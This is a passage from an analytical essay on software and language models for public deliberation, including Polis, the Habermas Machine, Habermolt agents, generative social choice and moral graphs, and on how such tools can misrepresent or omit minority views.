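Gelauff could not reproduce the opinion groups that Polis had reported, even though its code is open and conveners often publish the votes. Each time Polis updates its map, it starts from the previous version, and the published data contain only the last one. Gelauff ran a similar calculation on the final votes without this history. It produced the same number of groups as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. He does not claim that his groups are more accurate. But conveners, journalists and researchers routinely treat the number of groups as a discovery about the public, when it depends partly on the order in which the software did its calculations.

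He also describes a bug that disabled the priority formula from March 2025 to July 2026, so Polis gave every statement an equal chance of appearing next. Conveners used the faulty code for over a year even though it was public, which shows that publishing code does not ensure that anyone checks it.

A language model is harder to check. Grossi argues that its text cannot be justified to the people it affects, because nobody can in practice replicate the computation behind it, which may involve trillions of hidden parameters. This seems too strict, since a careful reader can compare a summary with its sources without knowing how the model wrote it, although the comparison takes longer as the group grows.

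The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of up to five, and opinions averaged 65 words. A member with access to the other four opinions could have read them in about a minute and judged whether the group statement was faithful. A thousand such opinions would contain 65,000 words. Current models can process that much text at once, but a person would need about four and a half hours to read it and would have to remember who said what.

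Tessler and colleagues ask how anyone would know whether such a statement was based on hallucinated opinions, which the model had made up. Suppose it reports that many participants fear losing their jobs to automation. In a crowd of 1,000, some people probably do, so the claim would sound right even if nobody had written about it. In a group of five, the members would notice that nobody had mentioned jobs. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* explains that language models learn patterns of language, not whether statements are true. Restricting a model to a fixed set of documents makes it invent less, but it can still override them.

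Tessler and colleagues warn that a statement can also be accurate but nearly empty. If one person in 20 objects to a clause, a random group of five will contain no objectors 77% of the time, so the clause can survive, but a random group of 1,000 will contain about 50. A system designed to satisfy everyone will drop that clause and others like it until only something like "AI should benefit society" remains. A system that allows some opposition can keep more substance.

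Tessler and colleagues suggest using AI to help with the checking. In an experiment they cite, people found more flaws in summaries when they were shown criticisms written by a model. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a more detailed remedy that links each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. The software would look for contributions similar in meaning to the clause, then remove them and generate the clause again. If the clause changed or disappeared, those contributions had probably influenced it. Participants could ask what their own text had affected and challenge any clause that misrepresented them.

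This would divide the checking among people who each know one part of the material best. A participant can see that the software has misstated her opinion without reading the other 999. But the proposal is untested, and it allows each person at least three challenges per round. A thousand participants could raise 3,000 or more, and someone would have to rule on them. People whose views the software had left out would have no clause to check.

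### A hundred tables of ten

Tessler and colleagues' most promising answer to the problem of scale is hierarchical aggregation, which combines opinions in stages instead of all at once. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine drafts a statement of common ground for each table. It then sorts the tables into ten clusters of ten and combines the statements within each cluster into one. Finally, it combines the ten cluster statements into a single text.

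Each resident could then check the process in stages by reading the ten opinions from her table, the ten table statements from her cluster and the ten cluster statements behind the final text. If opinions and statements were as long as in the 2024 experiments, she would read about 3,200 words, which would take about 13 minutes. She would check only the path from her own table to the final text, but people at the other tables could check theirs.

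The danger is that small majorities can win at every stage. Suppose a bare majority decides each time. Six people out of ten carry a table, six tables carry a cluster and six clusters carry the final text:

$$6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$$

So 216 people could prevail over the other 784. With a million people and six stages, 46,656 could be enough, which is less than 5%.

The 216 would have to sit six to a table at 36 tables. Random seating makes this very unlikely, since it would put about two of them at a typical table. But a convener who seated people by neighbourhood, or let them choose their companions, could come closer to this arrangement by accident, and an organised group could do so on purpose.

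Random seating can still harm a minority. Suppose 60% of the 1,000 people hold one view, 40% hold the other, and a coin toss settles every tie. On average, the minority will win about 27% of the tables but only about 6% of the clusters, so fewer than one of the ten cluster statements that go into the final text will express its view.

The Habermas Machine does not use simple majorities, and its drafts can combine several positions, so a losing side might keep a clause in the text at every stage. The 216-person example is therefore a warning about design rather than a forecast. This protection is incomplete because a draft that six out of ten people rank first still wins under the Schulze method. Tessler and colleagues also leave open who would rank or criticise a draft on behalf of a whole table.

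A convener could add a safeguard by asking all 1,000 participants to approve or reject the final text, which is 126 words long and would take each of them about half a minute to read. A statement that suited only 216 people would fail.

Tessler and colleagues say that hierarchical aggregation still needs testing in real settings. As a precedent, they cite a 2021 experiment in which a version of GPT-3, an early large language model, summarised whole books in stages because it could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Unlike a book summary, a group statement has to keep people's support as well as being accurate, and they may barely recognise it after two more rounds of rewriting. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* gives another reason for caution, citing a benchmark in which elaborate procedures for deliberation among several models did far worse than picking the best of several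 answers.

### Sending an agent instead

Even with tables of ten, people have to write, read and respond. *Habermolt* describes a public platform of the same name where AI agents do this for them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a text file of the user's views. If it judges that it has enough information about the user to contribute, it can then join deliberations by itself, as often as the user allows. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own.

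The Schulze method selects the winner, and repeats the selection whenever the rankings change. Users can edit or withdraw what their agent wrote. A weekly email shows them the one recent action that a language model picked as most likely to misrepresent them.

With agents like these, people's time would no longer limit how many questions they could have a say in. An AI developer could consult a million agents overnight about a proposed change to its model. Habermolt is far from that size. When its developers wrote their paper, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

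Their evidence does not yet support handing the job to agents. They measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, and those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. Longer files on users did not make the opinions more distinctive.

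The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and the people who gave them may have differed from the rest. The developers think the results suggest that the model's default view of a topic was replacing the information the agent had about its user. If that is right, a million agents could amount to the default views of a few models repeated many times, but the result would look like mass participation.

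They also compared ten ways of producing a single statement, with two language models as judges. The platform's own method scored highest for representativeness, but only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on its statements. A model told to be specific and to write one statement directly from the opinions scored 3.9 and 2.9. The developers conclude that representative statements tend to be harder to act on, which fits the worry about bland texts.

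The size of this trade-off depended on the judge. Each judge compared the statements with a baseline text from the point of view of each user's agent. One preferred the specific statement to the baseline in only 26% of the clear-cut comparisons, against 62% for the platform's statement. For the other judge, the figures were 87% and 93%, a much smaller gap. The size of the trade-off remains uncertain because there were only ten deliberations and no human judges.

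Habermolt relies on users to notice when an agent gets them wrong, and they rarely intervene. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agent's opinions or may never have checked them. A correction can improve the agent's future opinions but does not fix earlier ones on similar topics. The developers recognise that this problem gets worse the more active an agent is. Delegation saves people the time it takes to deliberate, but they need to spend some of that time checking what their agent has said.

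They also miss the discussion that might have changed their minds. Enríquez and colleagues would object to this, and the developers acknowledge it. If Ruth and Daniel had each sent an agent to the housing consultation, Daniel's agent could have read Ruth's objection, given it due weight and ranked her clause first. Daniel would then have lost his place in the queue without knowing he had agreed to it.

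## Whether shared statements settle conflicts between values

Rahwan wanted society to decide trade-offs such as security against privacy. Suppose a company asks 100 people what its AI assistant should do if a user writes in a private message that he wants to hurt his brother. If the assistant alerts someone, it exposes a private conversation, but if it stays silent, the brother might be in danger. After the participants vote on three statements, Polis sorts them into two opinion groups, with 52 people leaning towards privacy and 48 towards safety.

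| Statement | Agree, group of 52 | Agree, group of 48 | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect both privacy and safety | 47 | 43 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Privacy first when they conflict | 50 | 2 | 52% | 0.06 |
| Safety first when they conflict | 2 | 46 | 48% | 0.05 |

Polis's group-informed consensus score is highest for statements with support in every group, so the first statement ranks far above the others. But the company's designers still can't tell from it whether the assistant should send the alert. Either of the other two statements would answer that question, but each scores badly because about half the participants reject it.

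The Habermas Machine might pick a different winner. If the same 52 people prefer "privacy first" to both alternatives, that statement wins under the Schulze method by 52 votes to 48. The assistant then has a rule, but a referendum would have produced the same one. The drafting model may never generate such a blunt statement, because it is meant to write something the whole group can endorse.

A negotiation might produce a fourth statement, that the assistant should urge the user to get help, and should alert the emergency services only if he names a victim and a time. The privacy side would give up complete secrecy, and the safety side would give up early warnings. If three quarters of each group accepted this, it would score about 0.55 on Polis, well above the two one-sided rules but below "protect both privacy and safety". A convener who took only the top statement would discard the compromise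 and keep a statement that doesn't settle when the assistant should alert anyone.

### What the published statements decided

One way to test whether a shared statement settles a conflict is to ask whether it requires anyone to give something up. In the Uber consultation, the shared statements about fair regulation and better taxis fail this test because they leave open who would pay. The statement on passenger insurance does better, since the pro-Uber group accepted it even though it would cost Uber or its drivers money. The minimum fare settled a harder trade-off, but it seems to have come from bargaining between the parties.

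Polis was also used in Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project that collected principles for a language model. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) lists some of them. One was that the AI "should always do the right thing", which rules nothing out. Another was that it should actively rectify historical injustices, and a third was that it should remain unbiased and state only proven facts. If a user asks for help designing a university's admissions policy, the second and third principles may call for different advice, and the list does not rank them.

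One principle on the list, that the AI should not give advice, did settle a trade-off. It would prevent the harm that bad advice does, but it would also rule out all good advice. Klingefjord and his co-authors chose these examples while arguing for a rival method, so the full set may be better than these examples.

The Habermas Machine's predecessor produced a more decisive draft on speed limits, which kept the current limits although one of the three participants wanted them lowered. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's statements were also informative, at least in small groups. A model writing for only three or five people can combine proposals that address their particular concerns. These examples are too few to show how often either tool settles a conflict, but they show that it can happen when the group is small or the concession is minor.

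### Agreement as a starting point for bargaining

Supporters can reply that a shared statement is useful even if it doesn't settle the conflict. If 90% of people want to protect both privacy and safety, the privacy side learns that its opponents don't want the company to read everything, and the safety side learns that its opponents care about the brother. Both sides can then stop arguing about motives and negotiate when the assistant should send an alert.

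A shared statement that rules out some options would be especially useful in a large group. Klingefjord and colleagues reject bargaining as a way to set the values of AI systems because participants would have to tell one another which trade-offs they would accept, which is hard with many people. The more options the statement rules out, the fewer trade-offs they have to discuss.

How many designs a shared statement rules out depends on its wording. Suppose the company is considering four designs for the assistant: never send alerts, send them only when a user names a victim, send them at any mention of violence, or forward every conversation to the police. A statement that the assistant should never report conversations without a threat in them rules out the last design. "Protect both privacy and safety" may not rule out any. Even people who want no alerts can claim that their design protects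 safety, because users who trust the assistant are more likely to let it talk them out of violence. A convener could therefore check which designs each popular statement rules out, and treat only those exclusions as agreed.

Without such a check, the company could announce that 90% of the public supports its approach and then choose the threshold for alerts on its own. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* warns that these systems risk producing a shallow consensus that ignores value conflicts. It proposes that every drafted statement include a "tension" line naming the conflicts that remain. Here, the line might read, "Participants disagree about whether a threat without a named victim justifies an alert." Nobody has tested this proposal. The line would not resolve the disagreement, but it would make it harder for the company to claim that there was none.

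### Reporting a proportional set of statements

Instead of seeking one shared statement, a convener could publish several that contradict one another but together represent the participants fairly. *Representation With Incomplete Votes* (Halpern et al., 2023) treats this task as a committee election in which the statements are the candidates.

Researchers who study such elections have a minimum standard called justified representation. When $n$ people choose a set, or slate, of $k$ statements, in any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve of the same statement, at least one member must approve of something on the slate. With 100 people and five statements, this applies to any group of 20 or more who all approve of the same statement.

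This standard is weaker than it sounds. If "protect both privacy and safety" is on the slate, no group of 20 can complain, because only ten people disapprove of it. The company could fill the other four places with paraphrases of that statement and still meet the standard.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Generative Social Choice* that a slate can provide justified representation while giving a minority more than its proportional share. Suppose three people are choosing three statements, and two of them share one view while the third holds another. A slate with one statement for the pair and two for the third person still provides justified representation.

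They therefore propose a stronger standard, balanced justified representation. Participants rate how well each statement captures their whole view of the issue, instead of just approving or disapproving. Each statement on the slate then has to stand for an equal share of the participants, so with 100 people and five statements, each one stands for 20 people. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and let $\omega(i)$ be the statement that stands for that person. The slate fails if some group $S$, some statement $\alpha$ and some rating $\vartheta$ meet all of these conditions:

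$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\vartheta \ \text{ for all } i\in S,\qquad u_i(\omega(i))<\vartheta \ \text{ for all } i\in S$$

A slate fails this condition if there is a group big enough to deserve a statement whose members would all rate some statement $\alpha$ at $\vartheta$ or higher, but each of them rates the statement the slate gives them below $\vartheta$. The statement $\alpha$ can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has written.

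Suppose participants in the privacy example rate their own side's rule 6 out of 6, the other side's rule 0 and "protect both" 3. If the slate has only one privacy-first statement, it stands for 20 people. The other 32 on that side would all prefer it to the statements that stand for them, and there are enough of them to complain. Adding a second privacy-first statement leaves 12 such people, which is too few. The 48 people on the other side need two safety-first statements for the same reason. The last place can go to either side or to "protect both".

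The designers can now see the conflict that the consensus statement hid. But two statements from each side don't show which side has the majority, and even knowing what people want would not settle what the assistant should do.

Fish and her co-authors designed their standard, balanced justified representation, to reward specific statements. In their example, two people choose two statements. Each person has a statement that suits them perfectly, which they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. Both rate two vaguer statements 2. Some standards add up each person's ratings and so favour the vague pair, which gives each person 4 points instead of 3, but balanced justified representation requires the two specific statements. Otherwise, they argue, the slate would fill up with vague, inoffensive statements that reveal little about what people think.

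All of this is harder when people vote on only some of the statements, the problem Halpern and colleagues studied. Even with only 14% of the possible votes, as in the Uber consultation, a convener can easily see how popular each statement was. But to find out whether the slate has ignored a group, the convener has to know whether the people who like a statement left off the slate reject everything on the slate. If the votes had been spread at random, about 34 of the 1,737 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair, and probably nobody would have voted on all six in a given set of six.

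A convener can get around this by choosing the questions as the votes arrive. For example, the software could provisionally put a popular statement on the slate, show it to new participants, and look for other statements that appeal to the people who reject it. Grossi, citing Halpern and colleagues, discusses methods that choose which statements to show to whom, usually with some randomness. He also observes that almost nobody outside academic research has so far taken an interest in choosing a representative slate.

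### Letting a language model write the slate

A slate can only be as good as the statements available. Generative social choice, the approach of Fish and colleagues, uses a language model to write new ones. With 100 participants and five statements, the procedure is:

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Put it on the slate and assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest.
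3. Set those 20 people aside and repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

This procedure guarantees balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5. In the first round that assigns a statement to any of them, all 20 are still available, so their statement is a candidate, and its 20th-highest rating is at least 5. The procedure picks the candidate with the best 20th-highest rating, so everybody it assigns in that round gets a statement they rate at least 5. That includes at least one member of the group, as balanced justified representation requires.

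*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* called this the only method so far with provable guarantees of representation. However, the proof assumes that the language model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement, and that it can always find the best statement anyone could write.

The model also has to take in enough people's views at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if it could handle only 16 of the 100 participants at a time, no procedure could guarantee representation. The model could keep finding statements that suit the few people it considers each time and miss one that everybody would like. The researchers consider their worst cases contrived. If preferences have some structure, for instance because people differ mainly on a few dimensions such as religion and economic policy, a random sample of participants is enough.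 The sample size depends on how complex the preferences are and how many statements the slate needs, but not on the population size, so in principle the method could serve a whole country.

The researchers tested the method in August 2024 on opinions about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents who matched the population in gender and voting behaviour. Participants took a median of 26 minutes to answer questions in their own words and rate five sample statements. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then predicted withheld ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put 87% of pairs of ratings in the right order. It was bad at identifying which participants might agree with one another, so the researchers grouped them with separate clustering software and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

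They showed the resulting five statements to a new sample of 100 people and matched 20 people to each statement, choosing the matches that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". These are high ratings for such a divisive issue. But when GPT-4o read everyone's answers and wrote five statements directly, 78 people gave its slate one of the top two ratings. The more elaborate procedure did more to avoid ignoring a group. Its largest group with a complaint had five members, compared with nine for the simple slate, and a group would need 20 members for its complaint to count as a violation.

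Three of the five statements defended legal abortion in very similar terms, and one opposed it in most cases. The fifth rejected abortion as birth control but accepted it when the mother's life is in danger and, early on, after rape or incest. It left open whether abortion should be legal in any other circumstances. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it instructed the model to omit anything on which people in a cluster fundamentally disagreed, unless it could find wording they would all accept. A slate meant to show disagreement between groups can therefore leave out disagreement within them.

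It also left out a compromise that about eight participants preferred, which was to allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. This position draws a definite line between the competing values, but eight people are too few to get one of the five statements. The procedure selects positions that describe people's views very well, so it can miss one that few people love but many could accept. The simple slate did include a statement of this kind.

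Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the method to models that make mistakes and proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to one point and the model is otherwise perfect, a group may get statements its members rate as much as two points lower than the one they wanted. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best possible one, a group needs 40 people instead of 20 to be sure of representation. The researchers also show that no other method could do much better with such a model.

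However, these bounds depend on the worst error, which cannot be inferred from an average error of 0.93. Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that does not require trusting the model. Participants would vote on one another's statements alongside the slate, and the convener would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group that the slate had ignored.

The 2025 version also limits the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements. A view held by nine people out of ten gets nine tenths of the words, so readers can see roughly how common each view is. Boehmer and colleagues tested their software on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 people in an earlier Polis consultation in Bowling Green. It beat four simpler methods on every set. But GPT-4o provided the ratings, so it is still unclear whether people would have felt better represented.

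### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues at the Meaning Alignment Institute think counting support is the wrong way to combine values. People often disagree because they live in different circumstances, and they often revise their values as they gain experience. If a convener picks the values with the broadest support, the result is what the researchers call "the fat middle of wisdom", and the insights of people who have learned more get lost.

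They borrow the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that matter for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

Their method has four steps:

1. A chatbot shows participants a message that an AI system might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. It interviews them about what matters in answering her, and may ask about choices they have made themselves.
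2. The chatbot turns each answer into a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. "Honesty" might become several cards, one about admitting the limits of the evidence and another about speaking from the heart when it feels risky.
3. Participants compare pairs of cards and choose the wiser one for that situation. A value counts as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there, for instance because it balances the other with a further concern.
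4. The software combines the comparisons into a moral graph, a network in which arrows lead from each card to those that people judged wiser in a given context.

This comes closer to Rahwan's task than a list of popular principles, because it asks people how their values fit together. In the case of the threatened brother, one card might be about keeping confidences and another about protecting people in danger. A participant who has worked as a counsellor might add a third, about raising your worries with the person who made the threat before you tell anyone else. If others judge that card wiser than the first two, the designers have some guidance for when those two conflict.

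The researchers tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive messages. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and that 89% considered the final graph fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody labelled them as experts. If this result holds elsewhere, it would be an advantage over Polis and proportional slates, which give no extra weight to experience.

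The method is less convincing when interests conflict. The researchers acknowledge that it does not suit situations that are fundamentally about who wins and loses. Two people could agree on the wisest way to think about housing and still both need the same flat. The study's participants were also judging how a chatbot should advise a stranger, so they did not have to accept a loss themselves.

The interviews may also remove part of the conflict. If a participant's stated value is "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot treats it as an ideological slogan and asks about choices in the participant's own life. The resulting card might be about helping the girl find older, wiser people to talk to. But someone who believes that abortion is murder is also claiming that nobody should be allowed to have one, and the card omits that claim. In this case, the depoliticisation objection applies to values cards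 as well. The researchers could answer that a chatbot advising one girl does not decide what the law should be. That answer is reasonable for a chatbot that gives advice, but much less so for a system that allocates housing or reports people to the police.

Judgements of wisdom also need an aggregation rule. If 60% of participants think confidentiality is wiser and 40% think protection is, somebody has to decide whether a majority is enough. The arrows could also form a circle, like the election results the Schulze method is used to resolve.

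### What the designers can use

The designers of the assistant could learn something different from each output:

| Output | What it can tell them | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus statement | Which designs nearly everyone rejects, if the wording is specific enough | What to do when the shared values conflict |
| Proportional slate | Which positions people hold and roughly how common they are | Which position should prevail, and which compromises people would accept |
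| Moral graph | Which considerations people find wiser in a particular situation | Who should bear the cost when one side has to lose |

They could use the slate to decide who needs to take part, the consensus statements to shorten the agenda and the moral graph to suggest compromises. They would still have to turn the result into a setting, such as how likely a threat must be before the assistant sends an alert. If the assistant's estimates are accurate, sending alerts in cases with a 1% chance of a real threat exposes 99 harmless users for every real threat. In cases with a 10% chance, it exposes nine.

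"Privacy first" and "safety first" do not specify how many harmless users the assistant may expose for each real threat it reports, and neither does a card about warning the user before telling anyone else. A convener could ask participants on both sides to negotiate that number. An auditor could then check whether the assistant stays within the agreed limit.

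## How far the mediator shapes the values that emerge

If a company asks people how many harmless users its assistant may expose for each real threat, it has already decided that the assistant will monitor private messages. Participants who oppose any such monitoring can't express that view with a number. Even if the company counts the answers fairly, participants have had no say on the biggest issue, which is whether the assistant should monitor private messages at all.

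Like conveners, the software's developers have this kind of influence, because they decide which statements people see and how to combine their votes. If a language model writes the results, its training may add leanings that neither the convener nor the developer intended. Removing such a leaning from a model is much harder than changing a convener's question or a developer's formula.

### The question and the seed statements

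The Uber consultation asked whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. Moats and Tseng point out that this yes-or-no question may have made two opposing camps more likely. The organisers could have asked how Taiwan should regulate Uber, if at all, although they accept that the answers might have been harder to turn into policy.

The moderator also wrote the first ten statements, two weeks before voting officially began. Three let participants say whether they were Uber users, taxi drivers or Uber drivers, and the rest covered subjects such as insurance, tax and peak prices. Two of the ten closely resemble the two practical ideas that Tang remembered from the fourth week, about displaying registration and joining several platforms. One was that Uber cars should carry clear markings, and the other was that drivers should be able to work for different taxi companies.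 Participants may well have developed these ideas further, but the convener's side raised them first.

Gelauff's study of Polis conversations provides a way to judge how typical this was. He catalogued 293 conversations, obtained usable data for 271, and analysed the 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. Together, these 119 contain almost 6.9 million votes. Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened, and in 61% of the conversations they added more later. The opening statements made up about 18% of the final list in the median conversation and 77% in one.

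Participants disagreed with the convener's seed statements more often than with one another's statements (29% of votes versus 17%). Polis maps participants along the dimensions where their votes vary most, so a divisive statement shapes the opinion groups more than one nearly everyone agrees with. The seed statements may therefore influence the groups more than their number suggests.

### What moderators remove and reword

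In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by type, participants submitted 37,366 statements and conveners rejected about 45% of them. The rate was lower in most conversations, but a few very large ones account for much of the total. Polis does not show participants whether a moderator has accepted their statement.

Rejected statements had drawn less agreement and more passes than other statements in the same conversation, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed statements that people found unclear or beside the point, and did not target unpopular opinions. But Gelauff could compare only statements that had at least ten votes before a moderator removed them, so the votes can't show how popular immediately rejected statements would have been.

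Moderators also reword what people write. Polis has no way to edit a statement, so a convener who wants different wording has to reject the original and enter a new version. Gelauff found signs of this in the statements that conveners added midway, of which 9.8% nearly duplicated one a participant had already written, while only 0.2% nearly duplicated one a participant wrote afterwards.

Rewording a statement can change what people are voting on. In the Uber consultation, several participants complained that the ministry had ordered Uber to stop operating and then failed to enforce the order. Moats and Tseng report that the moderator deleted four such statements, possibly because they were too long. A shorter statement, which the moderator probably wrote, said the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not need to give opinions on the matter. It ended up with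 more negative votes than any other statement. Someone who wanted the government to enforce its order but was glad to be consulted would have had good reason to vote against it. The original complaint might have done much better. A similar problem could arise whenever a convener edits the public's words, as Anthropic did with the principles it collected for its language model.

### Which statements people see

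The developer chooses how to order the statements that participants see. Polis's priority formula strongly favours statements that people have already agreed with. After ten votes on each, the software estimates the chance of agreement at 11/12 for a statement that everyone supported and 1/12 for one that everyone rejected. The formula squares this elevenfold difference, so the popular statement is 121 times as likely to appear next if the two are otherwise alike. Gelauff calculates that it is 961 times as likely after 30 votes.

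Polis now uses earlier votes to weight which statements it displays. This spares participants many bad statements, but it gives early arrivals extra power. If ten Uber drivers arrive first and all reject a taxi driver's statement, Polis will rarely show it to the taxi drivers who arrive later and might vote for it. Tang's rule of sending the link to every side within the same hour is a sensible protection against this, although Polis did not yet weight its display in 2015.

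The bug that disabled the formula between March 2025 and July 2026 made some conversations show every statement with equal probability. Gelauff sees this as a chance to measure the effect. Researchers could compare these conversations with those from other years, if they can identify which ones the bug affected.

### Two camps or several

Polis sorted the Uber participants into four groups on 15 July 2015, three on 16 July and two on 17 July. Moats and Tseng wanted to know whether the final two groups described the public well. A data scientist from Polis recomputed the groups for each day, and Moats and Tseng drew networks linking each participant to the statements they supported, then read the statements.

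Moats and Tseng found more varied positions on Uber than "for" and "against". Many members of the anti-Uber group liked the cheap rides and flexible work, and Moats and Tseng think it more accurate to describe them as opposed to legalising Uber in its present form. Many members of the pro-Uber group wanted the company to buy insurance and follow local regulations. Other participants wrote about long-standing problems in the taxi trade, such as poor service and too many taxis, or suggested using Uber for carpooling.

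These networks leave out disagree votes, which Polis uses. Moats and Tseng acknowledge that this omission could make the public look less divided than it was. Their evidence shows that the labels "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber" hid much of what people in both groups wanted, but because of the omission, it does not show that Polis was wrong to find two groups.

The map may also have affected the debate. The split into two groups came shortly before a wave of statements that simply praised or attacked Uber. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing participants two separate camps hardened the division, but they cannot rule out that the software had detected a division that was already forming. They suggest that Polis could always look for at least three groups.

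The number of groups depends heavily on such choices. Gelauff's recalculation on the final votes found fewer conversations with two groups than Polis had reported, and more with four or five:

| Opinion groups | Conversations, as Polis reported them (114) | Conversations, as Gelauff recomputed them (112) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
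| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

This would hardly matter if the groups were only an illustration, but Polis uses them to calculate which statements have broad support. Recall the example of 80 people and 20 people voting on two statements. Statement 1 had 76 supporters in the larger group and 4 in the smaller, and Statement 2 had 56 and 14. Now suppose the larger group contains 16 people who all support Statement 1 and all reject Statement 2, and the software makes them a group of their own. The votes stay the same, but the ranking changes twice:

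| Grouping | Score of Statement 1 | Score of Statement 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.79 | 0.70 | Statement 1 |
| Groups of 80 and 20 | 0.21 | 0.47 | Statement 2 |
| Groups of 64, 16 and 20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | Statement 1 |

With three groups, Statement 2's score drops to almost zero because one group rejects it completely. If a convener announced "the statement that unites us," the choice of statement would depend on both the votes and a decision about how to divide the voters into groups.

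Somebody also has to choose the scoring rule. A later version of the Uber consultation's page, *UberX 自用車載客*, lists 11 rules for selecting a few comments to represent the discussion. It measures a selection by popularity (the total number of approvals) and inclusion (the share of participants who approve of at least one chosen comment). These aims can conflict when the two most popular comments appeal to the same people. A rule that maximises popularity will pick both, but a rule that maximises inclusion may replace one with a less popular comment that somebody else likes.

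The choice of algorithm for summarising people's views can affect how well represented they feel. In a randomised trial that Gelauff cites, Venkat (2024) showed summaries from Polis and two other algorithms to a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by the summary produced with methods from computational social choice than by the one from Polis.

### Whose opinions a summary leaves out

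Anyone who has Polis's formula, the votes and the reported opinion groups can work out why a statement ranked first, even if they cannot reproduce the groups. No comparable formula determines what a language model includes in a summary, so researchers have to infer its tendencies from its output.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether these habits disadvantage minorities. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's in the country. Language models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and a scoring model rated from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each person's opinion.

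Every model did worse for people who said they were in the minority. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of 18 models in the main part of the study differed by only about 0.07.

People can be wrong about whether they are in the minority, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. One person, for example, welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race. Most models covered these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

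People who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly but said much the same as others, and few of them made really unusual arguments. The people who did make such arguments often did not think of themselves as a minority, so a convener who invites dissenters to come forward would miss many of the people whose ideas a summary is likely to drop.

A model scored the summaries of 1,000 opinions, and no human rated them. The researchers had trained this model on 3,600 human assessments of other summaries, and its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48. That is a moderate correlation, though much better than the roughly 0.20 that the best general-purpose language model achieved. The direction of the gap, which was the same for every model, is more trustworthy than its exact size.

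Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, examined which speakers language models leave out when they summarise a debate. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said from each summary alone, which it could not do if the summary had ignored that speaker. Software compared each reconstruction with the original speech.

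This indirect test was necessary because ordinary measures can miss the most serious errors. In a small example about spending money on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72 on one common measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62.

People who spoke in the middle of a debate tended to be represented worst in the models' summaries. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left many of them out entirely, while GPT-5 showed little of this bias. Speakers of languages with less text online were also represented less well, even when the models worked from official English translations. Most models represented left-of-centre parties better than others, mainly because the summaries included more of what those parties had said.

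Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias against the middle. Summarising each speech separately before combining the summaries reduced the bias in every model, but the gaps between languages and between parties remained. Phi-4's party gap became visible only with this method, because the model had previously left out too many speakers to show a pattern.

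The plan to combine opinions from a hundred tables in stages may stop a model from overlooking people because of where they appear in a long text, but it will not help if the model tends to drop their kind of view at every stage. Order may also matter less for short opinions than for speeches, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of the order in which the models read short opinions.

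### How rewriting moves opinions

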